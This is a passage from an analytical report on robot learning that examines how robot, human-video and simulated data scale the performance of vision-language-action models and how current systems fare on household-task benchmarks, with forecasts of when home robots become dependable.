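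The success rates are less encouraging than the trend. After fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task, LingBot-VLA completed about 17% of its attempts on the full benchmark of 100 tabletop tasks. This was the best result among the four models Wu and colleagues compared, and the next best was 13%. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA failed all 15 attempts at each of dozens of tasks. It succeeded in 87–89% of attempts on a simulated benchmark, which is a reason to read simulated results in this field cautiously.

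Other teams report similar trends:

- For *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), researchers trained models on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours. Most of the 20 groups of skills improved, though not all of them steadily. The models didn't receive equal amounts of computing, so some of the gain may come from longer training.
- In *UniWAM* (2026), validation error fell regularly between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data, and success on real tasks rose with it. In this experiment, at least, the error was a useful guide.
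- Generalist found a power law over more than 270,000 hours, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Models with about one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, but those with seven billion or more continued.

Generalist's result poses a problem for household robots. The onboard computer limits Spirit AI's models to under ten billion parameters, so if larger datasets need larger models, the computer may become the limit before the data does. However, Generalist measured prediction error, so its curve doesn't show how much data a robot would need to reach a particular success rate.

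*Physical AI* also cites a meta-analysis of 327 papers in which robot performance generally follows a power law and improves faster than performance on language tasks. This supports Han's premise. But according to the survey, success rates usually come from tens or hundreds of attempts, so the exponents are uncertain, and a small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimated hours of data needed.

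Some abilities also need much more data than others. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) found that handling fruit improved fairly smoothly with more robot recordings, while folding a heap of clothes depended much more sharply on the amount of data. The paper attributes this to the many shapes cloth can take during a long task. A robot could therefore look competent at tidying fruit years before it can do the laundry, which would fit an early date for robots attempting tasks and a late one for robots working in homes.

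Collecting data in more places may do little to improve a robot's precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, the ability to cope with new rooms and objects, from depth, the ability to do one movement exactly and reliably. It argues that the two are largely independent and that most research on scaling has pursued breadth. Recordings from a thousand more kitchens would teach a robot what bottles look like, but it might still screw the cap on crooked.

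### When more data makes a robot worse

Extra data can also lower performance. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with selected public robot recordings and added other sources one at a time. They then fine-tuned the models on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. These are the success rates, with the vision-language part of the model frozen during LIBERO fine-tuning.

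| Pretraining data | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Selected public recordings | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Plus recordings from other real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| Plus simulated recordings | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Plus recordings that describe movement by joint angles | 75.1% | 50.0% |

Every mixture worked better than no robot data, but the smallest worked better than the larger ones. Robots differ in their arms, cameras and control systems, and the same numbers can mean different movements on different machines. In tests on a real arm, where the operators didn't know which model they were running, the simulated recordings again worsened performance on several tasks.

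Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation. The paper's training schedule uses about 61 million samples, but the largest mixture contains about 180 million. If Wang and colleagues used the same schedule for every mixture, the model trained on less of the most useful data each time they added a source. Longer training might have made the drop smaller.

An average can also hide worse performance on individual tasks. In *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026), a single model trained on ten simulated tasks together succeeded in 53.6% of attempts, while ten separate models averaged 35.4%. But success at one task, moving a can, fell by 31 percentage points. Owners of household robots would notice such a drop if, for example, an update that taught the robot to load the dishwasher made it worse at clearing the table.

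Better training methods seem to prevent much of the damage. When the model was also trained with a compact code for the movement in the images, none of the ten tasks got worse. *VLAFlow* (2026) reports less harm from mixed robot data when the model also learns to describe its actions in words and to predict what the scene will look like next. The problem therefore looks solvable, but the industry's hours of data can't simply be added up, because a million hours at one company and a million at another may be less useful together than the total suggests.

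### Learning more from the same data

The data shortage could shrink without new recordings if better models need fewer demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the small vision-language model at the base of a typical VLA with one of 552 billion parameters and kept the robot data the same. On one set of simulated tasks, the large model succeeded 87.8% of the time with ten demonstrations per task, slightly more often than a two-billion-parameter model with 50 (85.6%). On a real robot, the large model plugged in a charger in nine out of ten attempts, and the small one in four out of ten. This suggests that some precision comes from knowledge the robot data doesn't contain.

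Robot data still mattered. In simulated kitchens, the large model reached 30.7% with 30 demonstrations per task, while the smaller models reached 43–46% with 100. The large model also runs on four data-centre chips, far more than Han's robots can carry, although a home robot could perhaps use a remote computer.

Smaller models can also need fewer robot demonstrations. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) adapted a model to an unfamiliar simulated humanoid with a fifth of the available demonstrations and got 49.5% success, compared with 47.6% for an NVIDIA model that used all of them. Nikolov, Albanese and colleagues argue in *SPEAR-1* that a major weakness of current models is that their vision-language part learned from flat images and understands three-dimensional space poorly. They added non-robot 3D data, and their institute, INSAIT, says the resulting model beats leading ones despite using 20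 times fewer robot demonstrations.

Robots can also improve through practice. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines robot recordings with general image-and-text data, then uses reinforcement learning on the robot, the last of Han's three training steps. This practice raised success by up to 15 percentage points on long tasks such as folding a shirt. In such tasks, small errors add up over hundreds of movements until the robot faces a situation that no demonstrator got into, and the robot's own attempts are the obvious source of recordings of those situations. Despite its title, the paper doesn't test larger amounts of data.

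### Hours or variety

The experiments support Han's premise fairly well, since performance still rises with data, at least in models that are large enough. But how fast it rises depends so heavily on what the new recordings contain that measuring the shortage in hours is close to meaningless. The experiments suggest that the data lacks variety, especially in places and tasks.

The simplest kind of variety doesn't take very much labor to collect. At 50 demonstrations per pair, the 1,191 pairs for the mouse task require about 60,000 demonstrations. Four people recorded the 3,200 demonstrations that the Tsinghua group's recipe calls for across two tasks in one afternoon, or 800 per person. At that pace, Spirit AI's 1,000 contractors could record 60,000 demonstrations of each of 1,000 tasks in about 75 afternoons, not counting the extra travel between homes.

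This deliberately crude calculation assumes that household work consists of a thousand short tabletop tasks. It gives a few months, whereas Gao estimates eight years. If Gao is right, most of the wait must come from things the calculation leaves out, such as cloth, fine movements, long sequences, unfamiliar requests and the robot's own mistakes. More recordings will help with some of these, but better models, sensors and practice on real robots may matter as much.

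Han expects robots to reach factories first, and a shortage of varied data explains why. Weak generalisation is enough for a robot that never leaves one building, as Physical Intelligence points out, and a factory can record its own production line and train the robot on that data. None of these experiments measures how many home kitchens, across how many tasks, a robot would have to train on to be dependable in a new one.

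## Experiments on substitutes for robot data

Teleoperation produces data only as fast as robots and their operators can work. A head-mounted camera costs much less, and a simulator can run all night. If data from these sources can replace robot data, the shortage should end long before robots have recorded anything close to Goldberg's 876 million hours. Most of the evidence concerns egocentric video, in which a camera worn by a person records their hands at work.

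### How a filmed hand becomes robot data

A video of someone folding a towel contains no robot commands, so researchers have to work them out from the picture. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, did this for 20,854 hours of video, in a project based mainly at NVIDIA:

1. Software estimates how the camera moved, by following fixed features of the room from frame to frame.
2. A second program locates 21 points on each hand, including the wrist.
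3. The two results together give the path of the wrist through the room. The researchers keep only its movement relative to where it was a moment earlier, so it doesn't matter where the person stood or looked.
4. An optimisation program finds the joint angles that bring a robot hand closest to the human hand's pose without exceeding the robot's limits. The robot hand in this project had 22 joints.
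5. The robot model trains on these wrist movements and joint angles as if a robot had recorded them.

Each estimate adds some error, especially when an object hides the fingers, and none of the steps recovers force. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found it hard to tell from video even how far a hand had opened, so they left grip out of their human data and the model learned it from robot recordings.

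In another method, a program compares video frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, without tracking the hand. Ideally, the code is the same whether a person or a robot makes the movement. A robot model first learns to predict the code, then learns from robot recordings which commands produce the movement.

Lin, Arora and colleagues tested these codes at the Toyota Research Institute and Tsinghua for *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*. Lin also led the 32-place experiment in Gao's group. The team trained 89 models, combining 523 hours of recordings from its own type of robot with data from other robots, 2,271 hours of human video, and ordinary pictures with text. The learned codes helped when robot data was scarce, but helped less as robot data increased.

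The same videos were more useful when a vision-language model added written descriptions of the movements. Models trained with these descriptions handled changed surroundings, new tasks and unfamiliar objects better. Recordings from other robots and ordinary pictures with text also helped. None of the extra data made a significant difference to tasks the robot already knew, so it mainly helped with generalisation, which is the ability robots need most in homes.

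### Where the gains level off

Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and fine-tuned them on five tasks that need nimble fingers, such as separating one card from a deck, using a syringe and unscrewing bottle caps. For most tasks they used 100 robot demonstrations. The average score for task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 and was still rising at the end. (They also give a formula for the prediction error, but it yields negative values above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error, so it presumably contains a misprint.)

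If the score kept rising at the same rate with every doubling, it would reach a perfect 1 at about 170,000 hours. Spirit AI had more hours than that in February, but in September Gao still described bottle caps as difficult. The score may rise more slowly as data grows, or Spirit AI's recordings and hands may be too different for the comparison to hold. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* also questions how much of the gain depends on a robot hand that closely resembles a human one. Some of the gain doesn't depend on that resemblance, since a robot with three-fingered hands improved too.

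A larger experiment shows more clearly where the gains stop. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, pretrained a world-action model, which predicts what the camera will see next as well as the robot's movements. They used up to 50,000 hours of human video, then fine-tuned the model on 50 robot demonstrations of each of 50 simulated tasks. In the scenes from the demonstrations, it succeeded 87–89% of the time regardless of the amount of human video. Its success in changed scenes kept rising:

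| Human video | New backgrounds and tabletops | New lighting, clutter and table height as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Between 100 and 50,000 hours of video, each tenfold increase added roughly 8 to 9 percentage points, and the last one added nearly 11. The gains were steady, but each one required ten times as much video as the one before.

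With 100 hours of each, robot recordings worked slightly better for pretraining than human video. With more hours, human video worked better, and a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of it did better in changed scenes than one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data. This is probably because the human recordings covered more places and tasks as the hours increased, given how much variety mattered in earlier experiments.

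Pretraining on human video also helped a real two-armed robot. Across four tasks, with 50 robot demonstrations for each, it raised the success rate from 57.5% to 87.5% in familiar conditions and from 2.5% to 67.5% when the tablecloth or lighting was different. The robot attempted each task only ten times per condition, but the second difference is too large to be luck. That improvement is important for home use, because a household robot has to cope with such changes.

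### Arms improve more than fingers

Human video seems to teach robots where to move their hands more easily than what to do with their fingers. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. They measured how well the models predicted movements in robot recordings not used in training.

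With a hundred times as much human video, the error in wrist position fell by 10–20%. Errors in wrist rotation and fingertip position did not consistently fall. The team suspects that small mistakes in hand tracking hide the fine movements. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters when an arm reaches for a cup, but it can change which part of a finger touches the cup. Human and robot hands may also need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object.

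In simulated kitchens, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model. Each model made 240 attempts, so the gains were only 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest a small real benefit.

The finger result appears to contradict *EgoScale*, where robots got much better at tasks with cards and syringes. But Yuan and colleagues stopped at about 1,850 hours of video, close to where the *EgoScale* curve begins. At that point, Zheng and colleagues' models also overfitted and their robots performed poorly. Finger skills may need more video, and they may also need the 100 robot demonstrations per task that followed the video in *EgoScale*.

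The collections also shrank greatly during preparation. The 1,850 hours in *EgoStudy* came from about 18,000 hours of raw footage, and Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 hours out of 104,000. They removed footage with hidden hands, jumpy tracking or long pauses. A company that announces a million raw hours could therefore have only 100,000 to 500,000 hours useful for training, depending on how carefully it recorded them.

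### The robot data that remains necessary

At Physical Intelligence, Kareer and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn something that appeared only in human recordings. They collected three to five hours of video for each of four tasks and mixed it with robot data for similar tasks. Success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home rose from 32% to 71%, and success at tidying a dresser rose from 25% to 50%. A robot that had only put eggs into cartons learned to sort them by colour, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 78%.

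These gains depended on pretraining with varied robot data. Without that pretraining, or with only a quarter of the variety of tasks and places in the company's data, the model did not benefit from the human video. The gains appeared at around three-quarters of that variety and grew when the company added recordings from other types of robot. Human video therefore increased the value of the robot data, which favours companies that already have a lot of it.

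Human video also wasn't always as useful as recordings from the robot itself. The two were about equally good for the egg and dresser tasks, but for clearing a table of unfamiliar objects, the model scored 25% with human data and 65% with data from the target robot. Recordings from a different robot had much the same limitation, so the problem may be due more to the difference in bodies than to anything specific to humans.

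The order of training matters as well. *AtomEgo* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined about 1,560 hours of robot data with 1,080 hours of human video and tested the models on seven real tasks. A VLA trained only on robot data succeeded in 43% of attempts in familiar conditions and 23% in changed ones. Mixing in the human video raised these rates to 46% and 41%.

A staged method gave 64% and 43%. The model trained first on human video, then on about 20 hours of people and robots doing the same tasks, and finally on the robot data. Those 20 hours are under one percent of the collection, so a small amount of matched recordings may be enough to make a large amount of human video useful. But the staged model cooked bread successfully in only two of ten attempts, while the model trained without human data succeeded in all ten.

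All these robots still received demonstrations of the test tasks. Gao's mid-2027 milestone requires a robot to make a reasonable attempt at whatever a person asks, and results are weaker on tasks without demonstrations. Ma and colleagues tested a second model on such tasks, giving it only an instruction and usually a picture of the desired result. On 20 real tasks, a model pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20.0% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised the success rate to 30.5%.

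In simulation, with a robot the model had never controlled, increasing the robot data from about 2,000 to 14,600 hours raised success from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding more than three times as many hours of human video then raised it to 13.9%, a gain less than a third as large. Human video may be better than robot data for recognising a new kitchen but worse for teaching a robot to do something it has never practised.

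### Gloves, trackers and worn cameras

Wearable sensors remove some of the guesswork in working out hand positions from video. *EgoDex* (2025) contains 829 hours of video with precise hand positions, recorded as people did 194 tabletop tasks in a headset that tracked every finger joint. Zheng and colleagues used gloves and wrist trackers to collect a smaller dataset covering 344 tasks, with about 50 hours from people and four from a robot. The people wore cameras in the same positions as the robot's, so the camera views matched too.

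Those four hours of robot data had a large effect. After this additional training, the robot learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing bottle caps, with one robot demonstration per bottle. The method failed without either the large video collection or the small matched one. Folding the shirt needed less precision than unscrewing the cap, which fits Gao's list of remaining difficulties.

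Sensors elsewhere on the body make it possible to record tasks that involve walking. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HuGE*, put trackers on people's wrists, waists and ankles while they picked up a cola bottle, carried it to a bin and crouched to put it in. A Unitree G1 humanoid then attempted the task 30 times with each of three training sets:

- With 110 robot demonstrations, it succeeded 13 times.
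- With 400 human demonstrations as well, it succeeded 18 times.
- After software had replaced the human hands in the videos with pictures of robot hands, it succeeded 20 times.

With so few attempts, the extra two successes in the last test mean little, and even the total gain of seven is uncertain. Each human demonstration took about 22 seconds to record, only slightly less than the robot's 27. The advantage of recording people was that it avoided interruptions from the robot's joints, which sometimes got hot enough to shut it down. The robot failed most often when picking up the bottle, partly because the weight of its hands, which more video of people can't change, upset its balance.

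Extra cameras on the wrists gave mixed results. They helped with two of the four tasks in the experiment by Kareer and colleagues and made little difference to the others. When Ma and colleagues introduced wrist cameras only during robot fine-tuning, the score of one of their models in changed scenes fell from 46% to about 33%. Companies that want to use wrist cameras on robots probably need them on people as well.

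Gloves and trackers measure the shape of a hand more accurately than video, but they don't supply the missing touch data.

### The dispute over simulation

Simulation avoids the conversion problem. A program moves a virtual robot, calculates what happens, and saves the camera images together with the exact joint angles and commands. Developers can change the lighting, colours and objects to produce thousands of variations. However, a robot trained this way also learns the mistakes in the simulator's physics.

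Those mistakes tend to be small for rigid objects. Six numbers are enough to describe where a mug is and which way it faces. A cable can bend anywhere along its length, so a simulator has to divide it into many pieces and calculate how they pull on one another, resist bending and rub against the table. This is presumably why Gao exempts rigid objects from his criticism of simulators. He told Reuters, as AsiaOne reported, that robots can learn some tasks only from real contact with objects.

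The Chinese company Galbot takes the opposite approach, pretraining its models on large amounts of synthetic data and fine-tuning them on a small amount of real data. In China Daily's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025), co-founder Zhang Zhizheng said that skills from virtual environments transferred "seamlessly" to new real environments. Galbot's robots were then fetching medicines from crowded shelves in more than ten Beijing pharmacies, and the company said they did so without human help. CATL has invested in Galbot and also uses Spirit AI's robots on its production lines.

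The pharmacies support Galbot's method but don't contradict Gao, since medicines mostly come in boxes and bottles. Galbot also showed a robot picking up soft snack bags at an exhibition. Soft bags are harder to handle than boxes and bottles, but a robot can grip one without predicting its exact shape, whereas threading a cable through a gap depends on where the cable bends. Neither company gave success rates for soft objects in these interviews.

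Zhang also said that factories demand 99.9–99.99% accuracy and that reaching it requires billions of data points. A simulator can produce that many, unlike a thousand contractors. But if it models a cable slightly wrong, every simulated example of that cable will contain the same error.

Other evidence suggests that simulation works better as a supplement. Simulated recordings worsened performance on several real tasks in the data-mixing experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used a simulator to fill in what human video leaves out, replaying people's movements on a virtual G1 and recording its joint angles and the direction of gravity. Adding this data raised average success on seven simulated tasks by three to five percentage points for two of their model designs, but lowered it by about two points for the third, which received a shortened version of the data.

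### Learned world models

A world model could get around the cable problem by learning from video how objects behave, without anyone writing down the equations. Given a camera image and a planned movement, it predicts the images that follow. Developers could use it to generate new recordings or let a robot practise inside it. Ordinary video of people handling cables and cloth would become training material.

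So far, training on video alone hasn't been enough. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 1,000 hours of human video without hand-movement data, and another on the same video with hand-movement data for about half of it. After the same robot fine-tuning, the first model succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with new backgrounds and the second in 34.8%. Further pretraining hardly improved the first model. It could learn how a towel falls without learning which hand movement makes it fall that way, so world models don't remove the need to track hands.

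Prediction still helps once a model has learned the movements. When another of their models generated a short video of the future before choosing its actions, its success rate with new backgrounds rose from 48% to 57%. In *AtomEgo*, however, adding human video to a world-action model lowered real-robot success from 28.6% to 20.7%. Wu and colleagues think visual prediction may have captured details specific to people or robots without connecting them to movements a robot could make.

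Neither experiment trained a robot on recordings generated by a world model, so the value of such recordings as training data is still unknown. But robots may be able to learn to handle cloth without any simulated data. In real-robot tests by Ma and colleagues, pretraining on human video raised the number of successful towel folds from five in ten to eight, and from one to six with a different tablecloth or lighting. The robot had 50 demonstrations of the task. Cables could be harder, especially where the robot has to feel when a connector clicks into place.

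### How long the shortage could last

For a fixed list of household tasks, the amount of robot data still needed looks manageable. At 50 demonstrations each, 1,000 tasks would require 50,000 demonstrations, or about 375 hours at the 27 seconds per recording in *HuGE*. Real chores take longer, and someone has to reset the room between attempts, but even ten times as many hours would be about an eighth of the nearly 30,000 the Beijing robot centre had delivered by September.

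The shortage lasts longer if developers rely on more human video alone to help robots cope with changed surroundings. If the 50,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM* doubled every year for eight years, and each tenfold increase added 8 to 11 percentage points, success in the hardest scenes would rise from 43% to between 62% and 69%. Even Goldberg's 876 million hours would raise it only to 77–88%, if the trend held that far.

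Better training could bring a similar improvement much sooner. A similar model trained with only 1,000 hours of human video succeeded in 29% of attempts in those scenes. When Ma and colleagues also varied the brightness and colour of the robot images during fine-tuning, the success rate rose to 52–54%. This common software technique apparently raised success about as much as eight years of doubling the data would. The two gains may overlap, since more data and varied images both teach a robot to ignore changes in appearance.

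Video can't shorten the wait in the same way for tasks that depend on information it doesn't record. To tighten a cap without cracking it, a robot needs force measurements, either from sensors that few people wear or from its own practice. Tasks nobody has demonstrated also still seem to need a lot of robot data. If the shortage lasts until 2034, these two gaps are more likely causes than a lack of people willing to film their housework.

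## Tests of household tasks in unfamiliar rooms

Spirit AI has released one figure for how well its robots work in home-like rooms, a 90% success rate for simple tasks in structured living-room environments. Reuters reported the figure in *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027* but didn't list the tasks, give the number of attempts, or mention whether the robots had trained in those rooms.

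The figure is hard to use without the number of attempts. Nine successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate from about 56% to nearly 100%, while ninety in a hundred would narrow the range to about 82–95%.

The rooms probably matter more. "Structured" presumably means that furniture and objects were in predictable places, unlike in most families' living rooms. In the real-robot tests described below, success rates range from almost zero to over 90%, and much of the difference depends on whether the robot had practised the task in that place.

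### From one step to a day's work

Most chores have many steps, and a robot has to get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*^*n*. The table applies this to a robot that does 20 ten-step tasks a day.

| Success per step | Success per ten-step task | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 13 a day |
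| 95% | 60% | 8 a day |
| 99% | 90% | 2 a day |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 every five days |

If Spirit AI's 90% success rate applied to single steps, the robot would finish about a third of its chores. If it applied to whole chores, the robot would still fail at two chores a day.

Real failures are not independent. A robot that has trouble seeing glass will fail repeatedly with the same tumbler and do well with everything else. This clustering leaves more chores free of errors than the formula predicts, but makes a second try less likely to work.

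### Trying again

This arithmetic changes if the robot can retry, which is Han's argument about the tissue. If it notices every failure and its second attempt also succeeds 90% of the time, success per step rises from 90% to 99%, and success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%.

More generally, if the robot notices and repairs a share *r* of its failures, its success rate per step rises from *s* to *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*. Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *r* in *AgentRoboCritic*. In their study, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, controlled robots by writing numerical movement commands and had to state its intention with every action. A second copy of the model then compared camera images from before and after the action to judge whether the action had achieved that intention.

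Across 12 sets of robot tests, the model repaired 38.9% of its failed actions within the next ten actions and 57.7% by the end of the attempt. With *r* at 57.7%, a robot that gets 90% of its steps right the first time would finish 65% of ten-step tasks. That is nearly double its success rate without retries, but well short of the 90% it would reach if it noticed every failure.

Even when the robot could continue after a failed action, it was less likely to succeed. Du and colleagues found that attempts with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for attempts with none. Some of that difference must arise because harder tasks produce more failures. The same model controlled the robot and served as the judge, which could make its verdicts lenient, although the team found that they closely matched human labels for 400 actions.

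Retrying can't undo damage such as a broken glass or milk poured on a laptop, so it wouldn't reduce the number of accidents. A robot that does 20 ten-step tasks a day takes 200 steps, and if it succeeds at 90% of them, 20 fail. If one failure in 20 breaks or spills something, the household has one accident a day. To get down to one a year at the same failure rate, only one failure in 7,300 could do damage. Failing less often would also reduce accidents.

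### Spirit AI's result on RoboChallenge

The best-documented test of Spirit AI's own model is RoboChallenge's Table30, a set of 30 tasks for robot arms at a fixed table. According to *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the organisers keep ten robots of four types online and supply up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task. Developers fine-tune their models on these demonstrations, and the models then control the robots over the internet.

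The organisers found that the same model, task and objects could produce success rates from 0% to 100%, depending on who set up the test. Developers who tested their own models learned where to put a box for the robot to succeed. To prevent this, the tester now sees an image from an earlier recording laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, fine-tuned by the organisers, succeeded in 42.67% of attempts. In January 2026, Spirit v1.5 took first place with 50.33%, according to *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*. The published rates are all multiples of a third of one percent, which is consistent with 300 attempts, or ten per task. If so, Spirit v1.5 succeeded 23 more times than π0.5.

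Results have since improved quickly. Chen (2026) reported a success rate of about 60% for the top model in *RoboChallenge Annual Report*, in slides posted in May. Xu (2026) reported in *榜单之外* that the best success rate was close to 70% by mid-November, but did not name the model.

In about a year, the best model's failure rate fell from 57% to a little over 30%. If it continued to fall by the same proportion every year, the success rate would reach 99% around the middle of 2032 and 99.9% in early 2036. Gao's earliest date for homes, 2034, is between those two dates. This is a rough extrapolation from one year of results on one benchmark. The remaining tasks are likely to be harder than those the models have already mastered, but new methods could speed up progress.

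Chen also gave the best results by type of task, apparently from January:

- simple picking: 85%
- sorting objects into classes: 52%
- tasks where the robot must remember what it has already done: 40%
- soft objects: 13.3%

Spirit v1.5 led in simple picking. All three top models succeeded every time at stacking bowls, but making a sandwich remained difficult. A robot with an overall success rate of 50% or 70% is therefore dependable at some chores and nearly useless at others. Such a robot may be easier to live with than one that fails at every chore half the time, because its owner can learn which chores not to give it.

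Table30 is a narrower test than work in an unfamiliar home, because the tasks are known in advance and come with demonstrations, and developers may train a separate model for each one. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a second track in which one model must learn all the tasks for a given type of robot. The report's model succeeded in 45% of attempts on that track, and the next best model succeeded in 37%. A household robot would also need one model for all its tasks, since its owner will want one machine that can do everything.

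The rankings also depend on trusting the developers. They run the models on their own computers, so Yakefu and colleagues can't check which model is controlling the arm, or even whether a person is. Spirit AI has published its model and evaluation code, so others can at least repeat its result.

### The same models in new places

According to Xu, 15 teams of outside developers in Shanghai had 48 hours in November to make a two-armed robot pick up fruit and vegetables, pack cosmetics into a clear box and sweep rubbish off a table. All started with LingBot-VLA 2.0, a leading model whose predecessor had ranked first in the 100-task tabletop comparison described earlier.

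One of the top three teams trained the model on the 647 demonstrations supplied by the organisers and got a success rate of about 10%. The demonstrations didn't include some of the objects, such as starfruit and green peppers. Over about seven rounds, the team then collected the robot's failures and added more than 700 new demonstrations to address them. Another team added over a hundred recordings that didn't match the tasks well and couldn't improve on its first-round score. Households don't have a team of engineers or 48 hours to adapt a robot to each new chore.

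*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which came out the same month, reported a much larger test. Paid operators took four types of robot to 124 real places, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. In the "open" part of the test, operators made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand. Two AI systems, neither trained on the task, then attempted it one after the other on the same robot, and the operator didn't know which was which. The systems were five VLAs, including π0.5 and LingBot-VLA 2.0, and three general-purpose AI models.

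The operators completed 5,699 of these comparisons in September and October. The comparisons covered six kinds of task, including picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling soft objects. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time on any kind of task.

In a separate part of the test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 fixed tasks, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of attempts with a single research arm and 93.6% with a pair of arms. Spirit AI's 90% in living rooms is close to those results. It would be ordinary for a good model in 2026 if the robots had practised in the rooms where the company tested them, but far more impressive than any result in this test if the rooms and objects were new.

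The contrast between 13% and 84–94% exaggerates the effect of practice, because some of the tasks operators made up were very hard. But the systems also did badly on easy tasks. Operators rated difficulty from 1 to 10, and the systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

Operators also scored how far the robot got, which matters for Gao's mid-2027 milestone because it requires only a reasonable attempt. Average progress was 56.6% on the easier tasks, so robots often got well into tasks they didn't finish. On the hardest tasks it was 3.5%, so the robot usually failed almost at once. Today's systems can therefore make a reasonable attempt at many simple requests, but not yet at "whatever a person asks".

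The trained models failed near the end of tasks as well as early on. When closing a laptop, one VLA brought the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. π0.5 brought the lid nearly shut every time and closed it fully 17 times. A viewer of a short video would probably count all of the near-closures as successes, even though the owner would still have to press the lid down when the robot didn't finish.

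Operators also stopped some tests because the robot might do damage. They ended one model's drawer test after one attempt and another model's microwave test after nine. Both models had trained on 100 demonstrations of the task, but that training alone didn't make them safe to run unsupervised.

### Homes and humanoids

Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 in 2025 to handle objects in unfamiliar homes. The company trained the model on data from many robots, web data, and labels describing what is happening in a scene. In the company's later experiment with human video, the robot succeeded at tidying tasks far more often than any system in the open part of *RoboColosseum*, but the company chose the tasks and recorded people doing them beforehand.

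Humanoids did worse than robot arms. Nguyen and colleagues tested a Unitree G1, which walks on two legs, on five tasks with 100 demonstrations each. None of the VLAs completed any task, and average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2% across models. Some of the difficulty must come from walking and balancing. A humanoid with legs may therefore take longer to become useful at home than one with wheels, such as the Moz1, even if both use the same training data.

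### Rankings and success rates

MolmoAct2, an open model, was the strongest of the five VLAs at all six kinds of task in *RoboColosseum*, but it completed only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

The same caution applies to Spirit AI's most recent success. In June 2026 its Spirit v1.6 took first place on RoboArena, where volunteers at several universities choose tasks and compare two unnamed models. It scored 1,924 points against 1,881 for a model from NVIDIA, which helped create the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If the points work like chess ratings, a lead of 43 means Spirit v1.6 would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the runner-up. The scores don't measure how often either model finishes a task.

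The lead was also uncertain. RoboArena marked Spirit AI's position as low-confidence because it rested on few comparisons, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* on the blog itcanthink.

### Simulated households

Simulators let researchers test longer chores in more rooms than they could with real robots. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, measures both how often a robot fully completes a chore and what share of the chore's goals it achieves, according to its *Challenge Leaderboard*. The winner of its 2025 challenge completed 12.4% of attempts and achieved about 26% of the goals on average, according to Wizwand's *Robot Learning on BEHAVIOR 2025 (private)*. NVIDIA's team came second with 11.4%. These results are a year old, and a new challenge would probably produce higher scores.

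RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, shows how errors build up. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) reproduces results for π0, the predecessor of π0.5:

| Type of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single skills seen in training | 34.6% |
| Combinations of skills seen in training | 6.1% |
| Combinations absent from training | 1.1% |

If each skill succeeds 34.6% of the time, a chain of two should succeed about 12% of the time and a chain of three about 4%, so multiplication roughly accounts for the second row. The third row is lower still, which suggests that unfamiliar combinations are harder for reasons other than their length. Newer models do far better. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the strongest of the four leaderboard entries in the same report, averaged 57.4% across all three types, though it was tested in kitchens that were part of its training.

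On 25 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a test in which general-purpose AI models control a simulated G1 in ten tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice attempts and may keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

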